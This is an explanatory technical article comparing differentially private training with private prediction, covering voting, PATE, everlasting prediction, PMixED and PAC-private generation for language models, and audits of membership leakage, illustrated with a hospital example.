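In private training, the weights must satisfy the definition of differential privacy. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, shrinks any gradient above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. The shrinking limits how far any one record can move the weights, and the noise hides the small remaining effect. For simpler models, the provider can instead add noise to the finished weights, or to the loss function before training (loss perturbation).

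Predictions are computed from the weights, so a hospital that trains privately can answer any number of queries without weakening its patients' protection. It could also give the weights to a recipient for retraining, and its own patients would stay protected whatever the recipient did. The recipient's patients would be protected only if the recipient also trained privately.

Private prediction can leave the weights completely unprotected. Dwork and Feldman apply its definition to the whole exchange of queries and answers, however the user chooses the queries.

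| | Private training | Private prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What satisfies the definition | The weights | All the answers taken together |
| Number of queries | Unlimited | Usually fixed in advance |
| Giving the model to a recipient | Keeps the guarantee | Ends the guarantee |

The last row shows the formal difference between serving a model and handing it over for retraining. If a provider relies on private prediction, its proof covers only the model's answers, not its weights.

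### Prediction by vote

The basic algorithm for private prediction works with any kind of model:

1. Split the training records into separate groups.
2. Train an ordinary model on each group.
3. For each query, count how many models vote for each label.
4. Return a label at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(β × votes).

A large β makes the majority label almost certain to win, and β = 0 ignores the votes. To find a safe β, consider what one record can do. It belongs to one group, so it can influence one model, and at worst it moves that model's vote from one label to another. One count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, which changes the ratio between the two labels' probabilities by a factor of e^(2β). Each answer therefore costs up to 2β, and B answers cost up to 2βB. To stay within ε, the provider needs

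$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2B}$$

van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, use β = ε/B, which is twice as large. Their proof leaves out the total that the algorithm divides by to make the probabilities add up to 1, and that total can also change when a vote moves. Their setting therefore guarantees only 2ε. The proof by Dwork and Feldman uses ε/2 for a single query, which agrees with the formula above.

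Suppose the hospital trains 256 models and they vote 200 to 56 for "pneumonia". With ε = 1, the service returns the majority label with these probabilities:

| Queries to be answered | δ = 0 | δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The last column is better because a small δ allows a tighter bound on the total privacy loss, one that grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. But an answer from a service designed for 1,000 queries still isn't much better than a coin toss, even though 78% of the models agree.

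Training more models would help. But to return the majority label 99% of the time over 1,000 queries with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the hospital would need that label to lead by about 9,200 votes. That requires at least as many models, each trained on different patients, so few hospitals could do this.

### Where private prediction needs less data

In theory, private prediction can need far fewer training records than private training, at least for answering a single query. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose some rule in the class is always right. Dwork and Feldman show that voting can then reach an error of α with a number of records roughly proportional to

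$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon \alpha}$$

and that no other method of private prediction can do substantially better for every class. Private training with δ = 0 replaces d with another measure, the representation dimension, which can be much larger. For linear rules on p measurements that each take N possible values, d is about p, while the representation dimension is about p² log N.

The gap is clearest for a rule with a single cut-off. Suppose the hospital predicts pneumonia whenever a patient's white-cell count is above some number. If the count can take N values, private training with δ = 0 needs a number of records that grows with log N. On a continuous scale, private training is impossible, however many records the hospital has. For private prediction, Dwork and Feldman need only

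$$n \ge \frac{12 \ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha \varepsilon}$$

records, and N doesn't appear in the formula. With ε = 1 and α = 0.02, about 2,800 records are enough for an average error of at most 5.4%, provided that some cut-off classifies every patient correctly.

Their algorithm sorts the patients in the training data by white-cell count. To answer a query about a count x, it starts with a probability of one half and goes through the patients with counts below x in order. It raises the probability by a factor of about e^ε for each patient who had pneumonia and lowers it by about the same factor for each one who didn't, keeping it between α and 1 − α. It then answers "pneumonia" with the final probability. Each patient affects only one step, so no single patient can change that probability much. The algorithm never chooses a cut-off, whereas a trained model needs one, and a good cut-off has to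 fall close to particular patients' counts.

Private prediction also has an advantage for some regression problems. Under standard assumptions, private training needs more records as the number of weights grows, while private prediction does not.

The advantage is less certain when no rule is always right, as with X-rays that doctors disagree about. The individual models then disagree more often, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the models it combines. Dwork and Feldman's general method for such cases averages the votes, adds noise, and needs a number of records proportional to 1/α³. For some classes of rules, private training needs considerably fewer.

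### Private training usually wins in experiments

Van der Maaten and Hannun compared the two approaches on the MNIST digits, using linear models and ε = 1. With δ = 0, voting among 256 models was the most accurate for small numbers of queries, but loss perturbation overtook it at about 80. Since their β was twice the safe value, the accuracy they measured for 80 queries is what a provider could get for 40. Loss perturbation therefore overtakes voting at about 40 queries, or one for each of the hospital's forty clinics.

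With δ = 10⁻⁵, two methods of private training did at least as well as voting at every budget. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, DP-SGD overtook voting among 16 neural networks at about 5 queries, but neither worked well. An unprotected network classified 86.6% of the photos correctly, and the best private one was at least 30% less accurate even with ε = 5.

Voting did relatively well when there were few training records. Extra records helped private training more, because each record then affects the weights less, so private training can add less noise to them. A small hospital that needs only a few dozen predictions might therefore still prefer voting.

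Van der Maaten and Hannun suspect that private prediction does worse mainly because the method of counting privacy loss is too pessimistic. It treats every answer as if one record could have changed it, even when nearly all the models agree.

PATE, which appeared in 2016, takes agreement between models into account. It adds noise to the vote counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count. When 250 of 256 models agree, removing one record would almost never change the result, so a later version of PATE counts much less privacy loss for that answer. But the privacy loss it counts depends on the private votes, so a service that stops answering when the total reaches a limit reveals something about them. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) conclude in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* that PATE therefore doesn't satisfy Dwork and Feldman's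 definition. A provider can partly fix this by also adding noise to the reported privacy loss.

PATE also avoids the limit on queries. The provider uses the vote to label a set of public images, trains a new "student" model on them, and puts the student on the server. The private records influence the student only through the protected answers, so it can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss. The method requires suitable public data, which it doesn't protect.

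### Answering without limit

Private everlasting prediction, which Naor and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no public data because it learns from the users' queries. According to Stemmer, the basic idea is as follows:

1. The provider splits its training records into groups and fits a rule to each.
2. It answers queries by a noisy majority vote. The rules agree on most queries, so most answers cost almost nothing.
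3. Once it has answered more queries than it had training records, it treats those queries and its answers to them as a new training set, and starts again.

The provider uses the original records only in the first round, so their privacy loss stops growing. The queries are now training data, and the definition requires the provider to protect them too. Naor and colleagues proved that a service that answers unlimited queries has to change in response to them, except on problems where private training is already easy.

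The method needs a number of training records roughly proportional to d²/(αε²), where d is the VC dimension. The general version also takes an impractical amount of computation, because the provider has to stop errors from building up between rounds. The method's accuracy depends on the queries coming from the same population as the training data. If the software firm sends noise instead of X-rays, it can spoil the predictions for every other user, but the privacy guarantee still holds because it covers any sequence of queries.

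Stemmer's version stays accurate as long as a fraction γ of the queries is genuine. For the general method, this requires about 1/(αγ) times as many training records, where α is the target error, or 40 times as many if the target error is 5% and half the queries are genuine. For some simple kinds of rule, such as checking whether each measurement lies within a range, Stemmer gives an efficient algorithm that needs far less data, but no such algorithm covers neural networks that read X-rays.

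### Private prediction for language models

A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so a letter of 200 tokens uses 200 predictions. One early method mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, but it was useful only with an ε of about 60, which gives almost no privacy guarantee.

Flemings and colleagues use a public language model to do better. Their method, PMixED, splits the private text into 80 parts and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each. For every token, it includes each of the 80 models with a probability of 3%. It mixes each included model's probabilities with the public model's, giving the fine-tuned model as much weight as the privacy budget allows. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token. Language models normally pick tokens at random anyway, so PMixED doesn't have to add noise. For about 9% of tokens, it includes none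 of the 80 models and samples from the public model alone.

They tested it on encyclopedia articles with ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 1,024 tokens, enough for about five letters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.63 |
| Private training with DP-SGD | About 33 |
| PMixED | 31.95 |
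| Fine-tuned without protection | 25.11 |

PMixED closed about half the gap between the public model and the unprotected one. Its guarantee also covers each of the 80 parts as a whole, while the DP-SGD model protected only single records. However, the DP-SGD model could have answered an unlimited number of queries. Raising PMixED's budget to 8,192 tokens increased its perplexity by 1.6, which would have cancelled out its advantage over the DP-SGD model. The first table in this section shows that ε = 8 is a weak limit.

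### A different guarantee: PAC privacy

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, report much better results from a method published in September 2026, but under a different definition of privacy. It works like this:

1. The provider forms 128 overlapping subsets of its private records, so that each record is in exactly 64 of them. It fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each subset and secretly picks one copy as the real model.
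2. For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates, and each of the 128 copies votes for one.
3. The provider adds noise to the real model's vote. The more the copies disagree, the more noise it adds, and if they all agree it adds none.
4. It releases the candidate with the highest noisy score, and updates its estimate of what an ideal observer could have worked out so far.

When the copies voted for their likeliest tokens, all 128 agreed 83% of the time, so most tokens needed no noise.

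The provider sets a limit b on the information that each token can carry about which copy is the real one. Over T tokens, the total is at most bT. An attacker who guesses whether a given record was in the real model's training data starts with a 50% chance of being right, and the answers can raise this to at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}$$

With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, the limit is 51.08%. It still weakens with use, rising to 84% after a billion tokens.

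The table shows how often the service predicted the next token correctly with this setting:

| Model | Choosing the likeliest token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.2% | 25.6% |
| PAC-private service | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all the articles without protection | 43.9% | 31.5% |

The service kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning in one case and 84% in the other. Most of the loss came from training each copy on only half the records, and the noise added little. Running 128 copies made the service about five times slower than a single model.

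Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with PMixED, setting both so that a membership attack could succeed at most 73% of the time. They measured how much of each method's improvement over the public model remained after adding the privacy protection. Their method kept 98% with a budget of either 100 tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. They used their own implementation of PMixED. Because they had only about 2,000 articles, they used at most 32 models instead of 80. PMixED might have done better with a larger collection.

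The two guarantees also differ, even though their limits are equal. Differential privacy holds for every dataset and every attacker, whereas PAC privacy assumes that the attacker has no idea which of the 128 subsets is the real one, and limits what the answers add to the attacker's knowledge on average. That assumption can easily fail. Each record is in half the subsets, so an attacker who finds out whether about ten particular patients were in the real training data can usually identify the real subset, and so learn whether every other patient was in it, without sending a query. Under differential privacy, an attacker who already knew this about every patient but one would still learn little about that patient from the answers.

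### Auditing the guarantee

A proof gives an upper limit on the leakage, and attacking the system in an audit gives a lower limit. If an audit finds more leakage than the proof allows, either the proof or the code is wrong. An audit could in principle expose an error like the missing factor of 2 in van der Maaten and Hannun's β.

*Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) audits PATE and three related systems using an attacker who tries to tell from the answers whether one extra record was in the training data. A reliable result takes about 100 million runs per query, so for most of the systems the paper estimates how the models would vote and simulates the runs instead of retraining the models every time.

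Leakage was much higher when the attacker could send the same query repeatedly than when the queries were ordinary test inputs. Ordinary queries include many easy ones on which the models agree, and it is hard to plant a record that changes the votes on many different inputs. For repeated queries, Chadha and colleagues suggest storing the first answer and returning it each time, though an attacker could presumably get around this by sending slightly different versions of the query.

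Leakage also depended on the attacker's control over the training data. PATE leaked the least, because it splits the data at random and the attacker can't be sure of changing any model's vote. A mislabelled record leaked more than an ordinary one, but with ordinary queries the leakage was negligible even for a planted record. CaPC, a version for several organisations that each hold a fixed dataset, leaked more than PATE. PromptPATE leaked the most, because it puts one private example into each copy of a language model's prompt, so anyone who controls an example can reliably change a vote. When the attacker could repeat queries, PromptPATE's leakage came close to the theoretical maximum.

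The audit also suggests that the proofs for these systems overestimate the leakage. Chadha and colleagues calculated the exact leakage for the votes in their attacks, and it was lower than the value assumed in the published analysis. With a better analysis, a provider could therefore answer more queries under the same guarantee.

### What the bound leaves open

The standard definition protects one record, but a patient may have several. If ten of the X-rays come from the same person, the limit for that person is 10ε. With ε = 1, the odds could change by a factor of about 22,000. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's scans as one record and keeping them in the same group.

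Facts about the whole dataset get hardly any protection. An attacker may want to know whether 50 of 10,000 training images have some property, and the limit rises from ε for one record to 50ε for 50. The definition allows this by design, since a model that revealed nothing about its data as a whole couldn't make useful predictions.

Predictions can also still reveal exact text from the training data. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced the copies trained on a certain record to produce a token from it at the right moment. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, an attacker could no longer tell whether the real model had trained on the record, but the service still produced the token about half the time in either case. If the token were a patient's diagnosis, revealing it would harm the patient whichever copy it came from.

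The query budget has to cover all users together, because users can pool their answers. If the hospital gives each of its forty clinics a separate ε, the clinics could jointly learn as much as 40ε allows. But one hostile clinic could use up a shared budget and leave the others with no predictions.

None of these methods prevents copying. PATE trains a useful student from protected answers, and the software firm could do the same. If the hospital trains its logistic regression with differential privacy and then returns precise confidence scores, the firm can still solve for the weights. The patients lose no protection, because the weights were already differentially private, but the hospital's model is no longer secret. A small query budget would make copying harder with or without differential privacy.
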